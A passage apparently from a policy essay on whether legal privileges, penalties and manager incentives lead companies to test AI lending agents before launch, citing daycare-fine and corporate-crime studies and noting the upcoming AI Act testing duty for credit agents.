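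Nobody seems to have measured whether the lending privilege led lenders to run more tests. Measuring this would be difficult, because a privilege that works keeps the results out of view. Environmental audit privileges are a parallel, but they offer no clear answer. Some states went further, as Arlen and Kraakman note, and gave companies immunity for violations that they found themselves, disclosed and corrected. Such immunity should encourage companies to report what they find, but a company can report more violations without doing more to look for them.

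There is some evidence, however, that people don't respond to penalties as the arithmetic predicts. Okamoto and colleagues cite a study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which daycare centers began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw the fine as the price of a service. A modest penalty for launching an untested agent could similarly lead more companies to launch without testing if they treated it as a fee.

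The worked case also treats the lender as a single decision-maker, but in real companies the managers who decide whether to test may never pay for a mistake. Arlen and Kraakman cite studies that found certain corporate crimes were more common at companies that judged managers by short-term profits. Liability insurance weakens the incentive further. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report research that found only thirteen cases in 25 years in which outside directors had to pay with their own money. A sales manager who will collect a bonus this year and may leave before the lawsuit has little reason to delay a launch for a test, even if the test would save the lender $152,000. A company can correct this by giving the decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch date.

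The laws that apply to AI agents are too new to have produced evidence. The Texas defense has existed for less than a year, and the AI Act's testing duty for credit agents doesn't start until December 2027. From then on, the same vendors will have to test agents that assess credit but not agents that only sell loans, so researchers can compare the two. If vendors test both equally before and after the deadline, the duty probably made little difference.
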